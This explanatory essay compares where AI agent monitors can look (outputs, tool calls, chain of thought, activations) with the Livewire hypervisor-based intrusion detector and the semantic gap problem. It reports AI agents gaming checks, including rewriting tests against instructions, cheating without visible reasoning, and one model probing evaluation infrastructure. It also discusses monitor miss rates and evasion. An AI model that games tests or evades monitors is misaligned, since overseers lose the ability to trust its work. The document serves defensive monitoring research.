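# Choosing the Layer at Which to Monitor an AI System: Outputs, Tool Calls, Reasoning and Activations

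## What a monitor is and what it can read in an AI agent

In AI safety, a monitor is software or a model that reads evidence about an AI system's behaviour and raises an alarm or blocks an action. Developers, their business customers and outside evaluators all run monitors, increasingly on agents, which are language models that can use tools to edit files, run commands and search the web with little supervision. A monitor can read one or more kinds of evidence from an agent, called monitoring layers: the input and output text, the commands the agent sends to other software, the reasoning it writes as it works, and the numbers its neural network computes internally.

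Computer security faced a similar choice earlier. A detector inside a computer can see a great deal, but an intruder who takes over the computer can switch the detector off. For that reason, Livewire, a 2003 intrusion detector, ran outside the system it monitored. The trade-offs are harder to state for AI agents, partly because the layers differ in who is allowed to read them.

### The agent loop

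A language model takes in text and produces text, but it cannot run anything by itself. A second program, the harness, does that. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two work together in Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent whose harness runs on the customer's own computer.

The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working folder and the user's request. The model's server converts this text into tokens, which are whole numbers that stand for words or parts of words. The neural network then generates new tokens one at a time through a long series of calculations, whose intermediate results are called activations. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, in which it works through the problem. Then it produces either an answer or a tool call, which is a structured request for outside software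 to act. In Bolin's sample record, the tool call is a request to print the contents of a file. The harness runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The model may make hundreds of tool calls before it writes a message to the user instead, which ends the loop.

The prompt can be an incomplete record of all this. Every model has a limit on how much text it can take in at once. When a conversation nears that limit, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items, including an encrypted one that preserves the model's understanding of the earlier conversation. A monitor that reads only the current prompt, with no separate log, will miss whatever Codex removed.

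### Four layers and who holds them

The four layers sit at different points of the agent's loop. Inputs and outputs are the text at either end. Tool calls and their results pass between the model and the harness. The chain of thought comes just before a tool call or an answer, and activations accompany every token, including reasoning tokens. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, lists nearly the same layers: activations, chain of thought, external actions and communication between agents. Messages between agents are also text going in and out, so they can be grouped with inputs and outputs.

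In *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AISI report that draws on 25 expert interviews, Taylor (2026) judges chain of thought to be the most informative of these signals at present. Monitoring actions alone provides a minimum level of oversight, which Taylor considers insufficient. Methods that read activations are a promising but immature backstop, although developers have begun to use the simplest of them, the probe, in real products. A probe is a small classifier that detects some property from a model's activations.

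Ranking signals by how informative they are is of limited use to someone who cannot get them. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the company that trains a model, the company that builds a service on it and the person who types the request are usually different parties. They also hold different records.

A business customer that runs its own harness can read the inputs, outputs and tool calls directly. It also controls the computer where the commands run, whereas the developer sees only the commands and whatever results the harness sends back. The developer's servers process the inputs, outputs and tool calls too, but the developer might not keep them. OpenAI, for example, has agreed with some customers to retain none of their data.

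No setting in Anthropic's programming interface returns the raw chain of thought, according to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation. Customers can get a summary written by a different model, but on newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, they get an empty field unless they ask for the summary. The interface also sends customers the full reasoning in encrypted form, so that their software can send it back with the next request. AWS's *Thinking encryption* describes the same arrangement for Claude on Amazon's cloud. OpenAI likewise tells developers that its interface does not return reasoning text. For zero-retention customers, Bolin explains, OpenAI keeps the decryption key but not the data, so an investigator who wanted to read the reasoning after a run would need both the customer's encrypted copy and OpenAI's key.

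Outside evaluators can read only what the developer gives them access to, which varies by model. OpenAI gave the evaluation group METR access to GPT-5's reasoning for the experiments in METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), but METR could read only a summary of Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* quotes the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview but leaves GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of its analysis of reasoning because the institute lacked full access to theirs.

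Activations are the least accessible. They exist briefly in the memory of the machines that run the model and are lost unless someone deliberately saves them. The developer of a closed model can read them, and so can anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware. A cloud host operates the machines, but that alone does not give it the right or the tools to record activations. An ordinary customer of a closed model has no access to them.

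### An agent that edits the test

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a program that fails a test, which is a short piece of code that runs part of the program and checks the result. The agent leaves the program unchanged and edits the test until it passes.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) deliberately provoked this behaviour. It altered the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written specification, so that an agent could pass only by violating the specification. In one task, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the altered test required two objects to be different when a correct program makes them the same. The instructions forbade changes to the tests and asked the agent to stop if it found a flawed one. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed the test's condition and added a comment to justify the change. The justification had some merit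 because the test was wrong, but the model's misconduct was ignoring the instructions.

This is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) classifies it as "test-oracle tampering", where the oracle is whatever decides if the work is correct. Such behavior was common in 2025 models. GPT-5 passed 54% of one set of impossible tasks that Zhong and colleagues built from real software repairs, though it used other methods as well as editing tests.

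A monitor at each layer would have something to go on.

| Layer | What it would record | What it would leave unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | The rule against changing tests; a closing message that all tests pass | Whether these are still the original tests |
| Tool calls | The command that rewrites the test file, then the passing result | Why the agent made the edit |
| Chain of thought | Perhaps a plan to change the test, or a mention of the rule | Whether the written reasoning is complete |
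| Activations | A high score from a probe for reward hacking | Which step caused the score, and whether the probe has picked up something else |

The gap in the second row causes problems in practice. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) flags any edit to the test files in a collection of programming problems. In six cases, Google's Gemini agent solved the problem correctly but deleted the testing script, apparently because it had been trained to clean up after itself. A monitor that flags edits would count all six as cheating. The absence of an edit doesn't show that a solution is sound, either. In three other cases, Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test, including some it had never seen, with a solution that did not solve the problem in general.

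An agent's reasoning can show why it acted. In one example from *The Verification Horizon*, the agent acknowledged the restriction on modifying tests and then wrote to the test folder anyway, so it did not break the rule out of ignorance. But such remarks are often absent. The models that UK AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks often cheated without reasoning about it in their chain of thought. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much to reason at each step, rarely wrote any reasoning for the action that broke the rules.

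### Tampering, readability and evasion

Three criteria help compare monitors at different layers: how well the monitor and its records resist tampering, how readable its signal is, and how easy the monitor is to evade.

Tampering means disabling or altering the monitor or its stored records. Evasion is misconduct that an intact monitor fails to detect. The edited test illustrates the difference, because a test suite is a crude monitor that checks a program's behaviour and reports failures. An agent that rewrites the test has tampered with the monitor, while one that leaves the test alone and writes code that passes it without meeting the specification has evaded it. Zhong and colleagues showed that the remedies also differ. When they made the tests effectively read-only by restoring the originals before scoring, editing the tests no longer helped the agents, but other forms of cheating continued.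 Hiding the tests altogether brought cheating close to zero, but the agents then did worse on ordinary, solvable tasks.

Resistance to tampering depends mostly on isolation, the degree to which the watched system cannot reach or change the monitor. Even an agent that is not especially cunning can threaten that isolation. In one cybersecurity evaluation, UK AISI staff had misconfigured the task so that no solution existed, and a model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the evaluation infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but the institute acknowledges that it could have worked against a less carefully built system. People can tamper too. The company that deploys a model may have reasons to misreport which model it is running, a threat that Ansari treats separately from misuse by the user. Anthropic now protects one record from changes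 by its own customers. *Preserved thinking* explains that the interface to Anthropic's newest models rejects a request if anyone has altered the conversation that precedes a block of encrypted reasoning. The purpose is to stop rivals from extracting Claude's reasoning to train their own models, so any benefit to monitoring is incidental, and a customer can still drop the block and continue.

A signal is readable if the monitor, or the person behind it, can work out what it means. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures the legibility of a chain of thought by whether a human can follow the reasoning. This is a deliberately low estimate of what monitors in general could do, since an AI monitor might follow text that a person cannot. Raw activations are unreadable until a probe or similar tool turns them into a score. Even when the evidence is legible, a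 monitor can misjudge it. In METR's experiments, monitors quite often identified that an agent was doing something unrelated to its task but failed to rate it as suspicious.

An agent may evade a monitor deliberately, by hiding something, or unintentionally, because its misconduct happens to resemble normal work. The monitor's record of misses looks the same in both cases.

### Measuring detection

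Most monitors produce a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. The detection rate is the share of bad runs that score above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of benign runs that do. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so neither is very informative without the other.

AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", summarises a monitor over all possible thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores above a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting half:

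AUROC = P(bad score > good score) + ½ P(bad score = good score)

Suppose a monitor gives three bad runs scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and four innocent runs 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The bad run scores higher in eleven of the twelve possible pairs of one bad run and one innocent run. The AUROC is that fraction, 11/12, or about 0.92. A monitor that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1. A threshold of 0.55 catches two of the three bad runs with no false alarms. Lowering it to 0.25 catches all three but also flags one of the four innocent runs.

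In one experiment, METR gave agents an ordinary software task and a second task to carry out discreetly alongside it, such as installing a package with a known security flaw. The monitor, itself a language model, knew only about the ordinary task and gave each run a score from 0 to 1. METR set the threshold so that 5% of innocent runs would trigger an alarm. For one pairing of agent and monitor, the threshold was only 0.12, which suggests that such scores are better for ranking runs than as literal probabilities. Among runs in which GPT-5 completed the hidden task, the monitors caught 52% on average when they couldn't read its reasoning and 80% when they could. Access to reasoning made much less difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This may be because of the summaries, or because monitors already caught that model very often without its reasoning, which left little room to improve.

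Detection also depends on how complicated the work is. The monitors that Zhong and colleagues tested caught 86–89% of cheating on short, self-contained problems but only 42–65% on repairs that spread across many files. The rate at which the monitors flagged runs on ordinary tasks gives only an upper limit on their false-alarm rate, because most of the flagged runs that the researchers checked turned out to be real cheating.

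If misconduct is rare, as it may be, most of a monitor's alarms will be false even at a 5% false-alarm rate. Suppose one run in 10,000 is bad, so that a million runs include 100 bad ones. A monitor with METR's 80% detection rate will catch 80 of them and raise about 50,000 false alarms. AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because it doesn't depend on how common misconduct is.

### Blocking an action or reviewing it afterwards

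The effect of a false alarm depends on when the monitor acts. A tool call is only a request until the harness carries it out, so a blocking monitor can check the call first and decide whether to allow it. In Codex, depending on the settings, the harness asks the user to make this decision before it runs a command. A blocking monitor can prevent harm, but it delays every action it examines, has to assess each step without information about later ones, and interrupts legitimate work with every false alarm.

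A monitor that reviews afterwards reads the finished run. UK AISI's monitor for cheating reads a model's entire sequence of reasoning and actions, and labels both the run and the individual steps. Its designers revised it several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how much it misses by testing it on cheating that people had already found by hand. This kind of review can use a slower model or a human reader, and can connect an innocuous early step with a later one. But by then the agent's commands have already run. Some control schemes can roll an action back, as UK AISI notes, but that does not make a leaked password secret again. Later review also depends on a stored record, which the agent has had the whole run to try to alter, whereas a blocking monitor can read each request as it arrives.

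## Livewire: an intrusion detector moved outside the machine it watches

An intrusion detector monitors a computer for signs of a break-in. In the early 2000s, designers usually put it in one of two places. *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (Garfinkel and Rosenblum, 2003) described the choice as a trade-off between visibility and isolation.

A host-based detector runs on the computer it protects. It can closely inspect the programs, files and logs there, so an intruder has trouble passing off an attack as normal activity. But an intruder who gains administrator privileges can usually tamper with the detector, either to stop it from detecting attacks or to make it issue false reports. Some designers tried to hide their detectors with the same tricks that intruders use, which Garfinkel and Rosenblum thought easy to defeat. Others moved them into the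 kernel, the core of the operating system. This offered only partial protection, because many operating systems let a privileged user write to kernel memory, and blocking that access breaks legitimate software such as X11, which draws windows on Linux.

A network-based detector runs elsewhere on the network and reads the traffic to and from the host. It keeps working after a break-in on the host, but it has to infer from the traffic what is happening inside the host, and an intruder can make that difficult or impossible. It is therefore easier to evade than a host-based detector, though harder to tamper with.

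Garfinkel and Rosenblum proposed running the host inside a virtual machine and putting the detector outside it, with direct access to the virtual machine's memory. They named this approach virtual machine introspection and built a prototype, Livewire. The NDSS Symposium, the security conference where they presented it, gave their paper a Test of Time Award in 2019. With 1,751 citations, it was the conference's most cited paper from 1995 to 2009.

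### Isolation, inspection and interposition

A hypervisor is a thin layer of software that lets one physical computer run several virtual machines. Each virtual machine looks like a separate computer to the software inside it, and the operating system it runs is called the guest. Garfinkel's doctoral thesis, *Paradigms for Virtualization Based Host Security* (2010), traces hypervisors to the late 1960s, when they let users share expensive mainframes. Cheap hardware had made them largely unnecessary by the late 1980s, but companies later revived them to combine many underused servers on a few machines.

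The hypervisor typically runs in the processor's most privileged mode, and the guest, including its kernel, runs in a less privileged one. When the guest attempts a privileged operation, the processor transfers control to the hypervisor, which emulates the operation. The hypervisor also controls which physical memory each virtual machine can use and prevents them from accessing its own.

Livewire depends on three properties of this arrangement: isolation, inspection and interposition. Isolation means software in a virtual machine cannot read or change the hypervisor or another virtual machine, so even an intruder with full control of the guest cannot tamper with a detector outside it. Inspection means the hypervisor can read the virtual machine's entire state, including its memory, processor registers and devices. Interposition means the hypervisor can step in when the guest attempts certain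 operations, such as changing a particular register, and notify the detector. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) still gives essentially the same three reasons why introspection is effective.

Isolation gives Livewire the resilience of a network-based detector, and inspection gives it visibility comparable to a host-based one's. Interposition lets it enforce limits on hardware use even after an intruder has taken over the guest's kernel.

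### The parts of Livewire

Livewire's three main parts are a modified hypervisor, a library that interprets memory, and a policy engine that looks for intrusions. They run as separate processes on an ordinary Linux computer.

The hypervisor was VMware Workstation, a commercial product. Changing it was risky because a new bug could break the isolation that the whole design depended on, so Garfinkel and Rosenblum reused existing mechanisms where they could. For example, VMware's virtual devices could already read any location in the guest's memory, and the detector read memory the same way. The modified hypervisor accepted three kinds of command. Inspection commands read the virtual machine's state, monitor commands requested a notification when some event occurred, and administrative commands suspended, resumed, saved or restarted the machine.

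The library is necessary because the hypervisor cannot interpret the guest's memory. Suppose a detector has to check whether an intruder has altered sshd, the program that handles remote logins. The hypervisor can supply any page of memory, but the library must work out where sshd's code is and which parts of it are in memory. This gap between raw data and the concepts in a detector's rules is called the semantic gap. The library bridges it with detailed knowledge of one operating system, so each guest operating system needs its own library. To build theirs, Garfinkel and Rosenblum adapted crash, a tool for examining the Linux kernel after a failure. Crash could already examine a running kernel from inside the machine, and they found that running it from outside made very little difference.

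The policy engine uses the library and the hypervisor to decide whether an intruder has compromised the guest. If so, it responds, for instance by suspending the virtual machine. Its rules are short Python modules, and most of those that make periodic checks are under 50 lines.

### From "list the processes" to memory and back

A process is a running program. When a policy module needs a list of the guest's processes, the request passes through the system as follows:

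1. The policy engine sends the request to the library.
2. The library consults a description of the guest's kernel. As Anderson (2003), in *White Paper*, a guide to crash, explains, the tool needs a memory image and a copy of the kernel's program file that contains debugging data. These data give the addresses of the kernel's named variables and the layout of its records.
3. Linux keeps a record of each process, called a task structure. The library finds the address where it should start looking for these records and translates it into a location in the virtual machine's physical memory.
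4. The library reads the bytes at that location. The hypervisor makes the guest's memory available as a single flat file, so this resembles reading from any other file.
5. The layout tells the library which bytes hold the process's number, which hold its name and which hold the address of another record. It follows these links to find the remaining processes.
6. The library returns the names and numbers, and the policy engine converts them into ordinary Python data for the module.

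No program inside the guest takes part in this, so an intruder cannot falsify the result just by replacing the guest's own command for listing processes. But the method depends on an accurate description of the kernel. Anderson advises using the program file that belongs to the memory image, and warns that crash may not immediately support the newest kernels.

### Six policy modules

Garfinkel and Rosenblum wrote six modules as simple examples, and did not intend them as a complete security product. Four of them check the guest periodically:

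- The lie detector compares the guest's reports about itself with the contents of its memory.
- The program integrity detector computes a digital fingerprint of the unchanging parts of a running program and compares it with a known good one. It works page by page, because parts of a large program may not be in memory.
- The signature detector searches all of the guest's memory for strings of text that occur in known attack tools.
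- The raw socket detector flags programs that use a low-level form of network access. Some diagnostic tools need this access, but so do many hidden backdoors.

The other two respond to events as they happen:

- The memory access enforcer makes the kernel's code and certain important tables read-only. A kernel can protect its own memory in this way, but any malicious code with kernel privileges can remove that protection. It cannot remove protection that the hypervisor applies.
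- The network card enforcer stops the card from entering promiscuous mode, in which it picks up traffic meant for other machines, and from taking an unapproved hardware address.

The last two modules are blocking monitors. The periodic ones review the guest's state after the fact, so an intruder may do damage between checks. A host-based detector could do everything the periodic modules do, and Garfinkel and Rosenblum developed some of them by running Livewire inside the guest. Moving these modules outside made them harder to disable.

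### The lie detector

Intruders often install a rootkit, software that helps them keep control of a computer and hide their presence. On Linux, an administrator can list the running processes with the command ps, which relies on shared code and an interface to the kernel. A rootkit can remove a process from the list by altering ps, the shared code or the interface. But the hidden process is still running, and the kernel normally still has a record of it.

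The lie detector gets the list of running processes in two ways. It connects to the guest through a remote shell and runs ps, as an administrator would. It also uses Livewire's library to read the list from the guest's memory. If ps shows processes 1, 212 and 340, but memory also contains process 377, the module reports tampering. It makes similar comparisons with netstat, which lists network connections, and ifconfig, which shows network card settings.

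This method requires no prior knowledge of the rootkit or of which part of the guest the intruder changed. It can also use the output of ps on a compromised machine, even though that output is an unreliable record of what is running, because a running process missing from it is good evidence that someone is hiding something.

The two readings can differ even when nothing is wrong, because a process may start or finish between them. Suspending the virtual machine would not solve this, since ps cannot run while the guest is suspended. Garfinkel and Rosenblum worried about the problem but found that it caused no false alarms in practice. They do not say how many comparisons they made, and a busy server with many short-lived processes would be a harder test.

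The lie detector can find only concealment that makes the two lists differ. It will miss an intruder who runs a malicious program openly under an ordinary name, or one who corrupts both lists in the same way.

Host-based tools had already used such comparisons to find intruders. *Stealthy Malware Detection and Monitoring* (Jiang, Wang and Xu, 2010) describes a later system, VMwatcher, that also compares lists of files and loaded kernel modules. To find hidden files, it can run the same listing command inside and outside the virtual machine. Jiang and colleagues point out that software must bridge the semantic gap before making the comparison, because a list of file names cannot be compared directly with raw disk blocks. A monitor can similarly cross-check two layers of an AI agent, such as its account of its work and its tool calls.

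### Tests on real attacks

Garfinkel and Rosenblum tested Livewire on a virtual machine with a fairly standard installation of Debian Linux. They downloaded, installed and ran publicly available attack tools, and restored the machine to a clean state after each one. They say they selected nine representative attacks, but their table lists eight. Garfinkel repeats the discrepancy in his thesis.

| Attack | Type | Modules that detected it | Module that prevented it |
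|---|---|---|---|
| cdoor | Hidden remote backdoor | Raw socket detector | None |
| t0rn | Rootkit outside the kernel | Integrity detector, lie detector | None |
| Ramen | Worm | Signature detector | None |
| lrk5 | Rootkit outside the kernel | Signature detector, integrity detector, lie detector | Network card enforcer |
| knark | Kernel rootkit | Signature detector, lie detector | Memory access enforcer |
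| adore | Kernel rootkit | Signature detector, lie detector | Memory access enforcer |
| dsniff | Tool for intercepting network traffic | None | Network card enforcer |
| SUCKIT | Kernel backdoor | Signature detector, lie detector | Memory access enforcer |

Every attack in the table was detected or prevented by at least one module. The lie detector caught all five attacks that could hide processes. The memory access enforcer stopped all three kernel attacks from installing themselves by blocking changes to protected tables. For the lrk5 rootkit, "prevented" seems to apply only to its bundled tool for intercepting traffic.

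The signature detector found every attack for which it had a signature. Surprisingly, it often found malicious code before anyone had run it, because traces were already in memory from the download or from files the system had recently read. Searching all of memory also caused false alarms at first. For example, the string "adore" is a good signature when a scanner checks a few selected files, but it is too common in memory as a whole.

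These tests show that the modules worked against real tools. They cannot establish a general detection rate, because the sample was small, the attacks were already public and none had been designed to defeat Livewire. Garfinkel and Rosenblum do not report a false-alarm rate.

Garfinkel and Rosenblum measured overhead by timing two tasks. Unpacking the Linux kernel's source code took no measurably longer with the two event-driven modules on, as long as nothing triggered them. The researchers tested the four periodic modules by copying the kernel's files from one folder to another. The overhead generally fell as the checks became less frequent, as expected, but the timings were erratic when the interval between checks was short. The event-driven modules did well partly because they monitor rare events that clearly indicate misuse. Garfinkel and Rosenblum warn that monitoring frequent events,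 such as every request a program makes to the operating system, could add a lot of overhead.

### What Livewire has to trust

The guest's data remains untrustworthy even when the detector runs outside the guest. Garfinkel and Rosenblum treat everything Livewire reads from the guest as "tainted", meaning that it could be misleading or even harm the software that processes it.

The library is the part of Livewire most exposed to attack. Its code came from a tool whose designers had not expected hostile input, and malformed data could make it hang or let an intruder take it over. Livewire therefore runs the library as a separate process with only enough privilege to inspect the guest's memory and registers. If the library hangs, the policy engine can stop and restart it.

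An intruder can also mislead a library that is working correctly. The library assumes that the guest's kernel matches its description, so it may give false results if an intruder has rearranged the kernel. Garfinkel and Rosenblum consider this problem fundamental to their approach, and claim only to "raise the bar" against the most obvious attacks. The memory access enforcer protects some of the structures the library relies on but leaves many others unprotected, including sensitive ones that change during normal operation. Some checks, such as simple signature searches and controls on hardware, would still work on a misleading guest because they assume less about how memory is organised. Later researchers distinguished this strong form of the semantic gap from the weak form, in which the guest is cooperative.

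The hypervisor must also be secure, because if an intruder takes it over, the detector is no longer isolated and its reports can no longer be trusted. Garfinkel and Rosenblum argue that a hypervisor is simple enough for programmers to get right, and cite two research examples with roughly 30,000 lines of code each. This argument applied less well to their own prototype, because VMware's code was not public, so outsiders could not check it, and the hypervisor relied on a full Linux system underneath. In 2008, researchers at Core Security Technologies found a flaw in a later version of VMware Workstation that let programs escape from the virtual machine.

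Hiding the detector adds little protection. Garfinkel and Rosenblum pointed out that timing differences make a hypervisor almost impossible to hide and may also reveal the detector's activity. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* is more optimistic, saying the method is popular partly because an outside observer is hard to detect.

Some cloud customers now refuse to trust the hypervisor, so they use confidential virtual machines, whose hardware stops the hypervisor from reading their memory. This also rules out a detector like Livewire. *RealmEye* (Qu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) restores introspection on Arm's system for confidential machines by putting the detector in a small protected layer that already manages them. In a simulation of the hardware, the detector found a real rootkit that was hiding processes. It can also schedule its own scans, so a malicious hypervisor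 cannot signal the rootkit to clean up beforehand. Customers must still trust the hardware and the protected layer, and the paper does not analyze attacks on that layer.

### Failing open and failing closed

A detector can also crash or fall behind. It fails open if the activity it monitors continues without it, and fails closed if that activity stops until it recovers.

Host-based detectors generally fail open. If a detector running as an ordinary program crashes, the operating system has to keep running to restart it, so the whole system cannot be suspended in the meantime. A fault in a detector inside the kernel may crash the entire machine or help the intruder take over the kernel.

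Network-based detectors usually fail open as well. An intruder may be able to overload one with traffic, leaving the network unmonitored until the detector restarts. The network could in principle block all traffic until then, but many computers often share the connection, so one fault would cut them all off, and anyone able to crash the detector could shut down the network.

Livewire can fail closed with less disruption because the hypervisor can suspend one virtual machine without affecting the others. When a protected event occurs, such as an attempt to change the kernel's code, the hypervisor pauses the guest and waits for an instruction to continue. If the policy engine has crashed, no instruction arrives and the guest stays paused. The hypervisor can also suspend the guest when notifications arrive faster than Livewire can process them.

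This safeguard is weaker for the four periodic modules. If one fails between checks, no event pauses the guest automatically, although an operator can suspend it while the detector restarts. Livewire reduces the risk by giving each module a time limit, so that a stuck module does not prevent the others from running. Failing closed can also let an intruder halt the machine by crashing the detector. Garfinkel and Rosenblum accept this, and aim to ensure that an intruder who compromises the detector can at most deny service to the one virtual machine it watches.

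## The semantic gap and how far an observer must trust what it observes

Livewire's library was meant to bridge the semantic gap, a problem Peter Chen and Brian Noble raised in 2001 when they proposed running security services beneath the operating system. Researchers spent the next decade building other tools to bridge it. *SoK*, a 2014 review of those tools by Jain, Baig and colleagues, argued that much of the progress came from assuming that the watched system was trustworthy. That assumption often contradicted the reason for moving the detector outside the system.

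Bauman, Ayoade and Lin (2015), in *A Survey on Hypervisor-Based Monitoring*, give a definition that helps to locate the difficulty. They write a monitor as a function:

M(S, P) → {True, False}

An intrusion detector uses a mechanism M to check the watched machine's current state S against a security policy P, and returns True if the state satisfies the policy. When the detector runs inside the watched machine, an intruder can falsify S, rewrite P or disable M. Moving the detector outside protects M and P, but S still comes from the watched machine. Bauman and colleagues think that reading S from raw memory, without querying the machine's own software, can largely defeat false reports. Jain and colleagues are less optimistic, because an intruder can exploit mistakes in how a tool interprets that memory.

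### Listing processes from raw memory

When the hypervisor reads four bytes of a guest's memory, it can't tell from the bytes alone what they represent. Suppose they are 79 01 00 00 in hexadecimal. Read as an integer in the byte order most processors use, they are 377, which could be the ID of a running process. But 79 is also the code for the letter "y", and the four bytes could equally be part of an address or left over from a deleted record.

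Jain and colleagues use listing processes as their main example. The usual method, as in Livewire, is to follow the kernel's chain of task structures. In Linux 3.10, a task structure has more than 50 fields, many of which point to other records. One study of a running Linux kernel counted 29,488 core records of 231 types.

This method finds only the processes that are on the chain. It is risky to assume that every process is on it when an intruder may control the machine, so some tools search all of memory for anything that resembles a task structure. But a search can raise a false alarm if it reads memory while the kernel is partway through an update and its records are briefly inconsistent. It can also find records that the kernel has discarded but not yet overwritten.

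### Four ways to bridge the gap

The most direct approach is for an expert to write signatures by hand. A signature describes a certain type of record in memory so that a tool can recognise it. Bauman and colleagues examined 64 projects from 2003 to 2014, and 33 relied on this kind of manual work. Handwritten signatures are hard to keep up to date because any Linux release may rearrange the records, and developers release a new version every two or three months and fixes for older versions as often as every few weeks. Compiling the same source code with a different compiler can also rearrange the records.

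Other tools learn their signatures automatically. Some analyse the kernel's source code to find out which types of record point to which others. This is hard because a valid record may contain an old address that now leads to unrelated data. The kernel's own code never follows that address, but a simple tool might. Others run a clean copy of the operating system, exercise it with various programs and note which values appear in each field. Jain and colleagues compare this to supervised machine learning, in which a system trains on labelled examples and then classifies new ones.

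A hypervisor can also plant code inside the guest and have it report back. This largely avoids the semantic gap, since the planted code can request a list of processes from the guest's kernel like any other program. The hypervisor can protect the planted code from changes, but it cannot ensure that the kernel returns accurate information.

The last approach is to reuse the operating system's own tools from outside. *Space Traveling across VM* (Fu and Lin, 2012) describes VMST, which runs an ordinary program, such as the process-listing command ps, on a clean copy of the operating system in a separate virtual machine. When the program reads kernel data, VMST redirects the read to the monitored guest's memory, so trusted code processes untrusted data. Redirecting every read would crash the clean kernel, so VMST redirects only those that serve the inspection. It sends any writes to a private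 copy so that the guest doesn't change.

Fu and Lin tested VMST with 15 standard tools. Seven produced the same output as they had inside the guest, and the other eight differed only because of timing. For example, ps lists itself when it runs inside the guest but not outside. VMST worked with 20 versions of the Linux kernel, although the older ones needed 53 extra lines of code. The tools ran 9.3 times slower on average. Two custom tools that worked directly in the kernel ran up to 500 times slower, but one of them still listed every process in 0.06 seconds.

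VMST also easily exposed public rootkits that had altered the guest's code, because it ran the clean copy's code instead. Rootkits that had altered the guest's data were harder to find. Fu and Lin wrote an extra program that caught two of them, but other rootkits kept their modules hidden.

Jain and colleagues set out what each approach takes for granted:

| Approach | What must be true for the result to be reliable |
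|---|---|
| Hand-written signatures | The expert knows this version of the kernel, and the guest is not actively malicious |
| Learned signatures | The training copy is clean, the guest behaves as the copy did, the learned rules cover everything that matters for security, and an attack lasts until the next scan |
| Planted code | The guest's kernel lets the code run and gives it accurate information |
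| Trusted copy outside | The clean copy behaves identically to the monitored system |

These approaches also generally require the guest's kernel code to stay the same after the tool's designers have studied it. A hypervisor can help by making each page of kernel memory writable or executable, but never both, so an intruder cannot overwrite code that the kernel will run. It can also restrict the kernel to modules an administrator has approved, though this protection depends on the administrator recognising malicious modules.

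### Robust signatures

A signature may rely on a detail that is normally constant but that the operating system never uses. An intruder can change it without consequences, and the signature will then miss the record. *Robust Signatures for Kernel Data Structures* (Dolan-Gavitt, Srivastava and colleagues, 2009) looked instead for details that an intruder cannot change without crashing the system or breaking the hidden program.

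They studied the record that Windows keeps for each process, which has 221 fields. They ran 20 programs, including Minesweeper, a web server and two antivirus tools, and used a modified hypervisor to log which fields Windows accessed. Windows never accessed 32 of the fields, and it accessed 72 for every program. They then overwrote each of those 72 fields with four kinds of data, five times each, for a total of 1,440 tests. After each change, they checked that the virtual machine still responded and that a test program could still accept a network connection and create a file. Every change to five of the fields caused a failure, but no change to 29 others did, even though Windows had accessed them for every program.

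The researchers built their signature from the 15 fields that had proved hardest to change safely. They collected these fields' values from 184 processes on clean machines and looked for patterns. One resulting rule requires a certain address to be either zero or a multiple of eight in the kernel's part of memory.

In tests on three memory images, the signature raised no false alarms and found every process, including one that a rootkit built for the test had hidden from two existing scanners. One of those scanners, PTFinder, relied on nine fields, only two of which resisted tampering. Its author had chosen the fields by judgement, so the result is a good reason to test which features an intruder can change without breaking the system.

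The test used only three images, and Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues acknowledge that the method has limits. Trying every value of a single 32-bit field, at five seconds each, would take more than 680 years, so a field that seems robust may still have untested values that are harmless. An intruder can also fill memory with copies of real records to create false alarms. Most importantly, the method assumes that the intruder cannot alter the kernel's existing code. That code determines which fields matter, so the researchers could learn little from these tests about a kernel that worked differently.

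### The weak gap and the strong gap

This last assumption is an example of the central argument in Jain and colleagues' review. Designers of introspection tools learn what a guest's memory means from source code or a clean copy, then apply that knowledge to a guest that may have changed since. Every solution the review covers assumes that the guest behaves during monitoring as it did during training. This is reasonable for a healthy system, but a compromised system can present misleading structures to a tool that learned from a healthy one. The same concern arises for language models when a monitor learns from cooperative examples and then has to judge a model that may not be cooperating.

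Jain and colleagues noticed that researchers were using the term "semantic gap" for two different problems, often without saying which one they meant, and proposed separate names. The weak semantic gap is the engineering challenge of building tools that can interpret a cooperative guest's memory, which they considered solved. The strong semantic gap is the same challenge when the guest may be adversarial, which they considered open. A solution to the strong gap could not assume that the guest was honest during training, or rely on what the source code implies about the guest without checking it as the guest runs.

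The semantic gap seems "solved" in the sense that several methods work, but they still take effort. *Bridging the Semantic Gap in Virtual Machine Introspection and Forensic Memory Analysis* (2025) describes interpreting raw memory as a common challenge and notes that traditional approaches rely on handcrafted rules or manual analysis.

Jain and colleagues also suggest ways to make progress on the strong gap. One is to modify the guest's operating system so that it has to supply evidence of what it is doing. In InkTag, an earlier system, a program that requests that the kernel load a file into memory also reports the request to the hypervisor. The kernel then has to identify which change to memory fulfils the request, and the hypervisor checks that the pages contain the file. The hypervisor has to trust the program but not the kernel, and an intrusion detector usually has no such program to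 rely on.

Another suggestion is to look for contradictions. An earlier tool, Lycosid, compared the kernel's record of a process with a processor register that shows which process's memory is in use. Livewire's lie detector used the same principle.

### Continuous and periodic inspection

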